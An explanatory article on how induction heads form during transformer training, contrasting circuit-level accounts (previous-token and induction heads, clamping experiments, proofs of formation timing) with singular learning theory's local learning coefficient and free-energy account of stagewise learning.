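# How loss-landscape geometry and circuit analysis explain the same change in a neural network

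## What happens when a transformer forms induction heads?

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. When a text begins to repeat itself, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it there. A transformer has no induction heads when training begins. They usually form in a short window, during which the model gets much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Circuit analysts explain this change by identifying the parts of the network that changed, while researchers who work with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, study the shape of the error surface that training moves across.

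### Tokens, heads and loss

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over many positions. If the loss falls by 0.4 nats, the probability the model gives the correct token rises by a factor of about 1.5, on a geometric average.

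A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it processes text. There are thousands of them in a toy model and many billions in a large one. Training starts from random weights. At each step, an optimiser calculates the loss on a batch of text and moves the weights slightly in a direction that should lower it. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same test on successive checkpoints shows when the model gained an ability.

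Every position in the model carries a long vector called the residual stream, which begins as a code for the token at that position. Each layer in turn computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream at any depth as the initial code plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. A late layer can therefore use information that an early one added, which is why *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the stream a communication channel.

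A full layer consists of a set of attention heads and an MLP, which transforms each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Much of the work on induction heads uses "attention-only" models, which leave out the MLPs and are far easier to analyze.

An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, the head compares that position's query with the keys at the same position and all earlier ones. The better the match, the larger the share of attention, and the shares add up to one. The head then averages the values in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the average to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this splits into two separable jobs. One matrix product, $W_Q^\top W_K$, settles where the head attends. Another, $W_O W_V$, settles what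 it copies from there. ("Attend", "read" and "write" are shorthand for this arithmetic and imply no intention.)

### The induction circuit on "A B C A ?"

Suppose the context is A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens. B followed A last time, so B is a sensible guess for the next token. Two heads in different layers, together called an induction circuit, produce that guess.

The earlier of the two heads is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the residual stream, in a part of the vector that does not interfere with the encoding of the position's own token. After this layer, the stream at position 2 encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

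The later head is the induction head. At position 4, its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys are computed from the previous-token head's output, so each key encodes the token before its position. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, which also encodes A.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Added by the previous-token head | nothing useful | "A came before" | "B came before" | "C came before" |
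| Match with the query for A? | no | yes | no | no |

In the last step, copying, the induction head takes the value at position 2, which encodes the token there, and its output raises the logit of B.

Induction heads work because the keys are shifted by one place. A head in an ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because its attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares, and the key at B contains no information about the A before it. The rule also works for any A and B, including pairs that never occur together in normal text. Elhage and colleagues tested this by feeding a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They then checked the weights directly. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should tend to pair each token with itself, which shows up as positive eigenvalues. The induction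 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and the copying matrix.

The standard description of the circuit is nearly exact for the previous-token head but less complete for the induction head. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested it in a replication published alongside the 2022 study described below. Scherlis replaced the attention patterns of real heads with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, a simple match-the-last-token rule recovered about 65%, and adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the effect unexplained. The circuit can also be built in more than one way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) mentions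 evidence that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has heads that reach the same result by copying and shifting position codes.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at a series of checkpoints to find out when induction heads form and what else changes when they do. The models had between one and forty layers and up to 13 billion weights. The team tracked three measures, and later work in both loss-landscape geometry and circuit analysis uses versions of them.

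- The **previous-token score** of a head is the average share of attention it gives, from each position, to the position immediately before.
- The **prefix-matching score** tests for induction. The researchers generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and measure how much attention a head gives, from each token, to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Random tokens rule out any help from familiar word pairs.
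- The **in-context-learning score** concerns the whole model's behaviour and ignores its parts. It is the loss at the 500th token of a context minus the loss at the 50th. A model that makes good use of long contexts predicts the 500th token better, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. When researchers speak of "0.4 nats of in-context learning" they have dropped the minus sign.

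Papers describe the prefix-matching score differently. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as attention from the second A back to the first A. An induction head attends to B, the token after the first A, so this is probably a wording error. It still matters to anyone trying to reproduce the curves.

In-context learning improved abruptly in the models Olsson and colleagues studied. It was below 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training, in small and large models alike. The prefix-matching scores of certain heads rose sharply over the same period. The loss curve also showed a bump, a brief stretch of steeper improvement that was the only place in training where the curve was not convex. The bump is remarkable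 because the loss averages over so many different predictions that most new abilities leave no visible mark on it. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed none of these changes. The researchers called the event a phase change and compared it to ice melting.

In a token-by-token comparison on the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models were much better after the phase change at finishing the name "Dursleys", which the passage repeats. They were worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley". This new mistake is stronger evidence of what the models had learned than the improvement is, because many mechanisms could explain the improvement, but the mistake is exactly what a match-and-copy mechanism would produce.

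This evidence is still correlational, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge a serious confound. The phase change may be when a model learns to chain heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be only one of several results of that ability, and another might account for the gain in in-context learning.

Their answer was to change the architecture. In the "smeared key" models, each head has a trainable number $\alpha$, and its key at position $j$ becomes a blend of two neighbouring keys:

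$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. The key at B now contains some information about A without needing an earlier head. If induction drives the jump, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. Both predictions held. The one-layer result also weakens the confound, at least for small models, because a one-layer model has no layers to chain.

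Olsson and colleagues also found evidence by removing heads. When they knocked out the induction heads in a checkpoint of a small attention-only model, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Barez and colleagues explain that the architectural experiment adds to this evidence because an ablation shows that a model needs the head at that checkpoint, while the smeared key affects how the circuit forms. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, and they called that part of their case correlational.

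The formation of induction heads is easy to reproduce in small models and evidently does not require natural language. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only models on short sequences of handwritten characters with random labels. The task was to give the last character the label it had carried earlier in the sequence. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while because the model had learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. To find out why the change is so sudden, the researchers then held chosen activations fixed throughout training, a method they call clamping.

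When induction heads form varies much more between training runs than whether they form. For each dataset, Olsson and colleagues trained all their models on the same text in the same order, so their window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens may not apply to other training runs. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models of around a billion weights. The induction circuit reached its final size at 20 to 23 billion tokens in the two models trained on DCLM, a collection of web text, and at about 6 billion in the model trained on the Pile, an older and more mixed collection. The Pile model also belongs to a different model family, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

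*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides evidence that no special batch of text triggers the formation of induction heads. It traced which training examples did most to build the heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run, although the induction scores rose sharply. Replacing influential examples in the critical window with influential ones from earlier or later in training also worked, and consistently beat using random examples. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the examples in the window masked. Since a steady supply of ordinary text produces an abrupt change in the network, the cause of the abruptness has to lie somewhere in how the network learns.

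### The landscape underneath

Olsson and colleagues wrote that the phase change "must correspond to some very large feature in the loss landscape", but they did not pursue the idea.

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, for a given architecture and data distribution. If a network had only two weights, we could draw its landscape as a relief map, with the weights as coordinates and the loss as height. Training would tend to move downhill on this map. A real landscape has millions of horizontal directions or more, but training still tends to move downhill.

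Two low places on such a map can have different shapes. One might be a round bowl, where a step from the bottom in any direction leads uphill. Another might be a long trough with a level floor, where a walker can go a good way along the bottom and stay at the same height. The trough is more degenerate, meaning there are more ways to vary the weights near that point without changing the loss. Degeneracy is different from a gentle slope, since even a wide, shallow bowl rises in every direction.

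Neural networks have many directions in weight space along which the loss does not change. For example, an attention head whose output matrix $W_O$ is zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so its query, key and value weights can take any values without affecting the loss. Once training makes the head useful, many of these directions disappear, because changing the weights now changes the predictions. Forming a circuit therefore plausibly changes the geometry of the loss landscape. Whether the network as a whole becomes more or less degenerate, meaning whether it has more or less of this freedom, has to be measured, since other parts may be changing too. Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer of the kind that forms induction heads and estimated its degeneracy throughout training with a quantity called the local learning coefficient.

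There are two accounts of how induction heads form. The **circuit account** explains the change by identifying the heads involved, what each computes and how they connect, and circuit analysts test it by intervening on those heads. The **geometric account** explains the course of training by the shape of the loss around the current weights. Its theory of degeneracy comes from singular learning theory.

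The circuit account and the geometric account could be related in at least three ways. They might be *rivals*, giving incompatible answers to the same question, in which case some experiment should have a different result depending on which is correct. They might be *complements*, with the circuit account covering what the network computes after the change and the geometric account covering why training passed through that change. Or they might be *levels* of one explanation, as temperature and the motion of molecules are for heat. Olsson and colleagues hoped for something similar with scaling laws, the smooth regularities that link a model's loss to its size and its data. They likened scaling laws to thermodynamics and circuits to individual particles, and thought the phase change might begin to connect the two. Showing that the accounts are levels of one explanation would take more than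 two curves that bend at the same time. Statistical mechanics made the connection in physics by deriving the large-scale quantities from the small-scale ones, and the equivalent here would be to derive the change in degeneracy from what the heads are doing.

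## How does circuit analysis explain why the change is sudden?

According to circuit analysts, the change is sudden because the parts of an induction circuit depend on one another. The previous-token head's record does not help the prediction until an induction head matches it against the current token, and the induction head has nothing to match until the record exists. Attending to the right token lowers the loss only if the head's output also raises that token's logit. Early in training all these parts are weak, so a small improvement in any one barely changes the loss. The optimiser follows the slope of the loss, so it improves each part slowly. As each part improves, the slope becomes steeper for the others, and learning accelerates. This would explain why evenly spread training examples produced an abrupt change in the experiments of *Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

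### Three numbers that have to be right together

Singh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy model that learns three vectors whose product has to match a target. The behaviour survives if we shrink each vector to a single number. Call the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, let the target product be 1, and let the loss be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2.$$

Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, each number moves at a speed equal to the downhill slope of the loss. For $a$ this gives

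$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

The factor $bc$ is the main reason the change is sudden. While $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, $a$ changes about a hundredth as fast as it would if $b$ and $c$ were already correct. If all three numbers start at the same value $x$, they stay equal, and the equation becomes $dx/dt = x^2(1-x^3)$. With a starting value of 0.1, this equation gives the following course of training.

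| Time | $x$ | Product $abc$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 8.1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 8.7 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.249 |
| 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.037 |
| 10.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.0004 |

After five time units, about halfway to the sudden drop, the loss has fallen by just over 1%. Then about 70% of the loss disappears between times 8.1 and 9.5, although nothing outside the model changes during that interval. While $x$ is small, it grows at a rate close to $x^2$, so the solution is close to $x = 1/(10-t)$, a curve that stays low for a long time and then rises steeply near $t = 10$.

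If we fix $b$ and $c$ at 1 and let only $a$ learn, the equation for $a$ becomes $da/dt = 1-a$, and the solution is $a = 1-0.9e^{-t}$. The loss no longer has a plateau and falls fastest at the beginning, and $a$ reaches 0.9 after 2.2 time units. If we fix only $c$, the other two numbers take 3.0 units to reach 0.9 and still start slowly.

The plateau lasts longer when there are more parts and when they start smaller. Reducing the starting value from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the time to reach 0.9 from 9.5 to 99.5 with three parts, from 3.0 to 5.3 with two, and from 2.2 to 2.3 with one.

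Singh and colleagues prove that the plateau comes from a saddle point at $a=b=c=0$, where the slope is zero but some directions lead down and others lead up. With three factors, all the second derivatives are also zero there, which makes the point highly degenerate. A step of size $\varepsilon$ in all three numbers lowers the loss by only about $\varepsilon^3$, compared with about $\varepsilon^2$ with two factors.

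### Looking for the parts in a real network

The toy model is only an analogy unless a transformer has parts of this kind. To check whether it does, Singh and colleagues used their handwritten-character task, which is small enough to train a model on in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", where letters stand for characters and numbers for labels, the right answer is 0. The labels are random in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The characters come from Omniglot, a standard collection for testing whether a model can learn from very few examples. They used five labels and one image from each of 50 classes.

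Each of the network's two layers had eight attention heads. The network's loss during the plateau was near $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing evenly between two labels. After the change, the network also handled characters from 100 classes it had never seen and pairs of labels it had never seen together, so it had learned a general procedure rather than simply memorising the 78,400 training sequences.

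Singh and colleagues divide that procedure into five computations:

1. A layer-1 head attends to the previous token.
2. That head copies the previous token's identity into the current position.
3. The layer-2 head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream. They call this routing.
4. The layer-2 head matches its query to the key that encodes the same character.
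5. The layer-2 head copies the label it has found to the output.

They then retrained the network repeatedly, clamping some of these computations at their ideal values from the first training step. Clamping, unlike ablation, gives the network a finished computation while it is still learning the others. If the lack of that computation had delayed the others, clamping it should shorten the plateau.

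To do this, the researchers clamped activations rather than copying in the layer-1 weights of a finished network. Copying weights does not work cleanly because each run writes its information in different directions of the residual stream, and a new layer 2 has to learn where to read. The finished weights helped much more when they came from a run with the same random start. To make the induction head's attention perfect, for example, the researchers set it to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. To make copying perfect, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the output logits. In all of these experiments, they studied the circuit built around a single layer-2 head, Head 3, which was the strongest.

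| What the researchers clamped | What the network still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, in one layer-1 head | Everything else | Nearly the same |
| The whole previous-token step (1 and 2) | Query–key match and copying | A much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying, with its routing | Previous-token step and query–key match | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
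| The induction head's attention (1, 2, 4 and the routing of queries and keys) | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| The previous-token step and copying | Query–key match | Close to exponential |

(The paper gives these durations in iterations, but a run of a million sequences in batches of 32 has only about 31,000 training steps, so the unit is probably sequences.)

Singh and colleagues conclude that the abrupt change comes from three interacting subcircuits: the previous-token step in layer 1, the query–key match in layer 2, and copying. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how the head finds the right token and had assumed that copying was easy. The clamps show that copying matters too, because supplying it makes the plateau much shorter, though it doesn't remove it.

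The evidence for smooth learning is stronger for copying and the query–key match than for the previous-token step. When the rest of the circuit is already in place, the network learns copying smoothly and the query–key match almost smoothly. None of the clamps leaves the previous-token step as the only part to be learned, so its smoothness is inferred from the pattern of the other results. The layer-1 clamp also makes the task slightly easier than in a real network, because it keeps the previous token's identity separate from the current token's instead of adding the two together.

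A further experiment strengthens the causal claim. Singh and colleagues clamped the attention of one layer-2 head at strengths ranging from perfect to useless, and left the other heads free to learn. As the clamped attention got worse, the loss curve changed gradually from a smooth fall to a slower one, and then to the usual plateau and drop. Clamping the head entirely onto the *wrong* label brought the smooth curve back. The network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one, so the head helped because it carried reliable information about the answer.

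### Why measurements at checkpoints miss this

Measuring each part at successive checkpoints of an ordinary run, as the phase-change studies do with prefix-matching scores, would take much less compute, but the results can mislead. In the three-number model, $a$ learns smoothly when $b$ and $c$ are in place. In an ordinary run, $a$ is only 0.2 at the halfway point and then rises sharply because its growth depends on theirs, so its curve looks as sudden as the loss curve.

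Singh and colleagues found the same problem in the transformer. At each checkpoint of a normal run, they made the induction head's attention perfect and measured the loss, which shows how good the copying was at that point. Copying improved earlier than the rest of the circuit, but still suddenly. Only the clamp showed that copying has no delay of its own. A head's score over time can therefore show when the change happened without showing which parts of the circuit delayed the others.

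Clamping also shows which subcircuit causes a delay. Singh and colleagues found that the drop in loss came later when they raised either the number of character classes or the number of labels. With the other subcircuits clamped, more classes slowed the query–key match but didn't affect copying, while more labels made copying much slower but didn't affect the match. This makes sense because telling more characters apart takes a more precise match, and reproducing more labels takes more precise copying. The three subcircuits were consistent across five random starts. The effect of extra labels was slightly less so, and in some runs without clamping the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

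### A proof for a simplified transformer

These experiments show that the parts delay one another, but they do not predict how long the wait will be. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the length of the wait mathematically for a simpler network and task. The network receives $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The items and labels are all random vectors.

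The network has two attention layers with one head each, then a linear output layer. It merges the query and key matrices into one and has no value matrices. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so pieces of information never overlap. With vectors of dimension $D$, the network has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D = 32$.

Muşat and colleagues prove that training uses only 19 dimensions of this space, whatever the size of the network. The proof needs three assumptions:

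- all weights start at exactly zero;
- each step follows the average gradient over the whole data distribution, without the noise of small batches;
- the data are isotropic, meaning that rotating all the items and labels together, or all the position codes together, leaves the distribution unchanged.

If a rotation does not change the data, it cannot change the average gradient. A matrix that stays the same under every rotation must be a multiple of the identity matrix, so each block of weights can only grow or shrink as a whole, and one number describes its size. The position codes allow one extra pattern, which links a label to the item before it. The allowed patterns require 3 numbers for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output.

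Only three of the 19 numbers grew large in the experiments, and together they form the induction head. Muşat and colleagues call them $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Of these, $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item, and $\gamma$ sends that label to the output. When the researchers trained only these three numbers, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly faster. A more standard two-layer transformer learned the same weight pattern, apart from some noise, so the structure does not depend on the simplifications.

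To work out the timing, Muşat and colleagues assume that only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can change, that the input vectors are orthogonal and of length one, and that the question is always about the last pair. Early in training, for large $N$, their equations reduce to approximately

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}.$$

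The network learns the output step first. Untrained attention spreads evenly over all $2N$ positions, so its average contains a little of the right label, and passing that average to the output lowers the loss slightly. The network learns matching next, and more slowly, because the signal for it is diluted twice. The first layer has picked up only a faint trace of each item, and the second layer still gives the right label only about $1/2N$ of its attention. Attention to the preceding item develops last because the slope for $\alpha$ is proportional to $\beta$.

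Muşat and colleagues prove that the three numbers always pass ½ in this order. The time $\gamma$ takes to pass ½ grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow in proportion to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs in the context therefore roughly quadruples the time an induction head takes to form.

Passing ½ is only an early step, though. With 16 pairs, the network at that point gives the right label about 3.3% of its attention, compared with 3.1% if it attended to everything equally. In the approximate equations, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep speeding up each other's growth, and they grow without limit as time approaches about $2.5N^2$. So the quadratic law should hold for a working head too, and the growth is slow for a long time and then very fast, as in the three-number model.

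The two models behave differently when they start at exactly zero. In the three-number model, the numbers stay at zero because the slope for each depends on the other two. Muşat and colleagues' network can leave zero because copying to the output is useful by itself, so "useless without one another" is too strong a description of its parts. The output part learns on its own first, following a smooth exponential curve like the one Singh and colleagues found for copying, and the other two parts learn afterward.

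The theory may also explain why a perfect previous-token pattern made so little difference in the clamping experiments. Those sequences had only two pairs, so even untrained attention put substantial weight on the right item. If that is the reason, the same clamp should help much more in long contexts.

A real network starts from random weights, outside the 19-dimensional space. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the theory to a wider family of tasks and to deeper networks. They prove that if training starts on a low-dimensional surface of this kind, it stays there. In their experiments, training that started elsewhere moved towards the surface, but they do not prove that this happens in general.

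### Other things the network is learning

In ordinary text, copying from the context competes with memory. A model can often guess the word after "Alan" because "Turing" has followed it so many times, without looking back at all. The 2026 paper works out how much this slows the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the share of questions about tokens too rare to memorise, and let $f_v$ be the share of the remaining questions in which the usual partner is the wrong answer. Once the network has memorised the usual partners, the gradient on the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

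$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. If both shares are 10%, the fraction is 19%. Memorising takes a single step from the current token to its partner, so the network learned it first, and the induction head came later. Repetition works the other way. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context, the gradient on the induction circuit is about $b$ times larger.

Memory can also help an induction circuit form. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on 12,800 classes of characters whose labels stayed fixed throughout training. The network first learned to copy labels from the context, then gradually switched to a mixed strategy of remembering the label and looking for it in the context. During the switch, the layer-2 heads hardly changed, while the layer-1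 heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

On data with random labels, where memorizing does not help, the same kind of network stayed on a long plateau. When the researchers gave it the finished layer-2 and output weights from the fixed-label run, it quickly learned to copy from the context, even though those weights had ended up serving the mixed strategy. A network can thus build part of an induction circuit for another purpose, which shortens the time it needs to learn the rest. But in a run whose data allowed only the mixed strategy, layer-2 weights had the same effect only if they were taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences, not earlier or later.

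### What the explanation leaves open

The clamping experiments deal with one layer-2 head, but the full network develops several that do the same job. When Singh and colleagues removed any single layer-2 head other than Head 3 from the trained network, accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy was about 98% without Head 3, about 98% with only Head 3, and 75% with only Head 2. An analyst who removed heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that most of them do nothing, because the remaining heads compensate for the missing one. Layer 1 has three previous-token heads, which also compensate for one another and feed the induction heads in overlapping combinations.

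The multiplicative account does not explain why a network forms these spare heads or in what order. Any one of the eight layer-2 heads could learn the task alone, only more slowly, so the extra heads seem to speed up training. But how fast each head learns alone does not determine the order in which they form together. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest to learn alone. Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence that later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Heads 1 and 5 were good at copying the two labels that Head 3 copied worst, but on the sequences that Head 3 got wrong, the other heads generally did worse than usual.

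It is also hard to predict which circuit will form. A three-layer network with one head per layer can build an induction circuit from any of three pairs of heads. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and found sharp boundaries between some of the regions where different circuits formed. Only one of the three circuits formed when its own parts started out strong. Another needed a large starting weight in a part it does not use, possibly because that part hindered a competing circuit.

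In larger models, the heads that first perform induction may later be replaced. All three of the billion-weight models in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* could do induction early in training, but the heads responsible changed over the rest of the run, and some that had been strong lost the pattern altogether. The models kept the ability itself, unlike the small Omniglot network, where competition between strategies made it fade. Dependence between a circuit's parts can explain why the first working circuit forms suddenly, but not why a network replaces heads that already work.

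## How does the geometry of the loss divide training into stages?

Researchers who use singular learning theory estimate one number for the whole network, the local learning coefficient (LLC), at many checkpoints. They plot it over training and treat the places where the curve levels off as boundaries between stages. They can estimate the LLC without knowing what any head does, whereas circuit analysts had to know the parts of the induction circuit before they could clamp them.

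### Counting the good weights nearby

The LLC measures degeneracy at a local minimum, a set of weights $w^*$ where no small change lowers the loss. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, defined a learning coefficient for a model's whole weight space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum.

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights near $w^*$ whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. As the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks too, and it follows the law

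$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ matter less, and if $m=1$ the logarithmic factor disappears. A low LLC means high degeneracy, because when $\lambda$ is small the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many of the nearby weights still meet a strict tolerance.

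For a loss of $w^2$ with a single weight, the weights within the tolerance run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For a loss of $w^4$, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2.

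The loss $(u+v)^2$ has two weights, but its LLC is also 1/2. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so the weights with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a strip along the line $u=-v$. The strip's width is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and its length does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For the loss $u^2+v^2$, the weights with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so the LLC is 1.

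When the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the LLC, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and a direction that never affects the loss adds nothing. The LLC is then roughly half the effective number of weights. In the three-number model from the previous section, the loss near a solution depends only on the product $abc$, so the LLC is 1/2 even though the model has three weights.

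Contributions to the LLC don't simply add when terms multiply each other. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through the example $u^2v^2$, which is minimized along two crossing lines. Its LLC is again 1/2, but $m=2$, so the logarithmic factor appears.

The LLC also measures complexity, because describing a point precisely takes more information when the acceptable region is smaller. Lau and colleagues show that halving an already small tolerance takes about $\lambda$ extra bits. A solution with a low LLC is simpler in the sense that a rougher description of its weights is enough.

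### Why curvature is not enough

The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is a more familiar way to describe a minimum. Its rank there is the number of independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically. The following cases, all with their minimum at the origin, show how rank and LLC can differ.

| Loss | Number of weights | Hessian rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
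| $100w^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $u^2+v^2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $u^4+v^4$ | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^4$ | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Making the bowl a hundred times steeper changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent, so the LLC does not measure how sharp a minimum is. The Hessian at the origin is zero for both $u^4+v^4$ and $u^2v^4$, although the second is more degenerate there.

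Fisher information has the same limitation. It measures how fast a model's predictions change as the weights move in each direction. If a model predicts a bell curve of fixed width centred on $u+v$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount doesn't change the prediction, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero. If the curve is instead centred on $w^2$, the Fisher information is proportional to $w^2$ and vanishes at $w=0$. It would also be zero there if the model ignored $w$, so it can't distinguish that case from this one, where moving $w$ a finite distance changes the prediction.

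Classical statistics mostly deals with *regular* models, in which different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction. All other models, including neural networks, are *singular*. In a regular model with $d$ weights, every minimum has an LLC of $d/2$, so the LLC could not distinguish stages of training.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on a second transformer, trained to do linear regression from examples in its context. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four stage boundaries on the LLC curve. This confirms that the LLC carries different information from these Hessian measures, but it does not show which kind of measure follows the network's development better, because the boundaries were defined using the LLC curve.

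### When the best solution changes

The idea that learning should proceed in stages comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. To find out how much the resulting posterior favours a region $W$ after $n$ data points, we add up how well every set of weights in the region fits the data. The negative logarithm of this total is the region's free energy:

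$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on the data and $\varphi$ is the prior. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. Watanabe proved that, for large $n$, the free energy around a minimum $w^*$ is

$$F_n(W) = n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n + \text{lower-order terms}.$$

The first term measures fit. The second comes from the volume law. With $n$ data points, weights whose losses differ by less than about $1/n$ are hard to distinguish. The volume of weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum is roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so its negative logarithm is about $\lambda \log n$.

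The first term grows faster than the second, so the posterior can favour a simple solution at first and a more accurate one later. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's and an LLC 20 higher. B gains $0.01n$ from its better fit and loses $20\log n$ from its greater complexity.

| Data points | B's gain from fit | B's cost from complexity | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184.2 | Overwhelmingly for A |
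| 19,000 | 190 | 197.0 | About 1,100 to 1 for A |
| 19,800 | 198 | 197.9 | Nearly even |
| 21,000 | 210 | 199.0 | About 57,000 to 1 for B |

The posterior switches from A to B near $n = 19{,}800$. Neither solution changes at that point, and the balance between the two terms shifts smoothly. But the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the terms, so increasing the data by about 10% moves nearly all of the posterior probability from A to B.

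The switching point is approximate because the calculation leaves out the lower-order terms. If those terms favoured A by 50, the switch would come about 5,500 data points later. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked on the LLC and its use in transformers, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that unknown terms of this kind could in principle prevent the jumps from happening in real systems.

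In the two leading terms, more data always makes fit count for more relative to complexity, so the posterior should move towards lower loss and higher LLC. But Hoogland and colleagues found that the LLC sometimes fell during training, including in one of the five stages of their language model. They point out that a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but they regard a full explanation of these stages as an open problem.

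### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

The theory describes Bayesian inference, where the posterior is a distribution over all possible weights that changes as the amount of data grows. Gradient descent instead moves a single set of weights step by step. To apply the theory to training, researchers assume that training steps play roughly the same role as data points in the formula, and that the network's weights tend to be where a posterior would concentrate.

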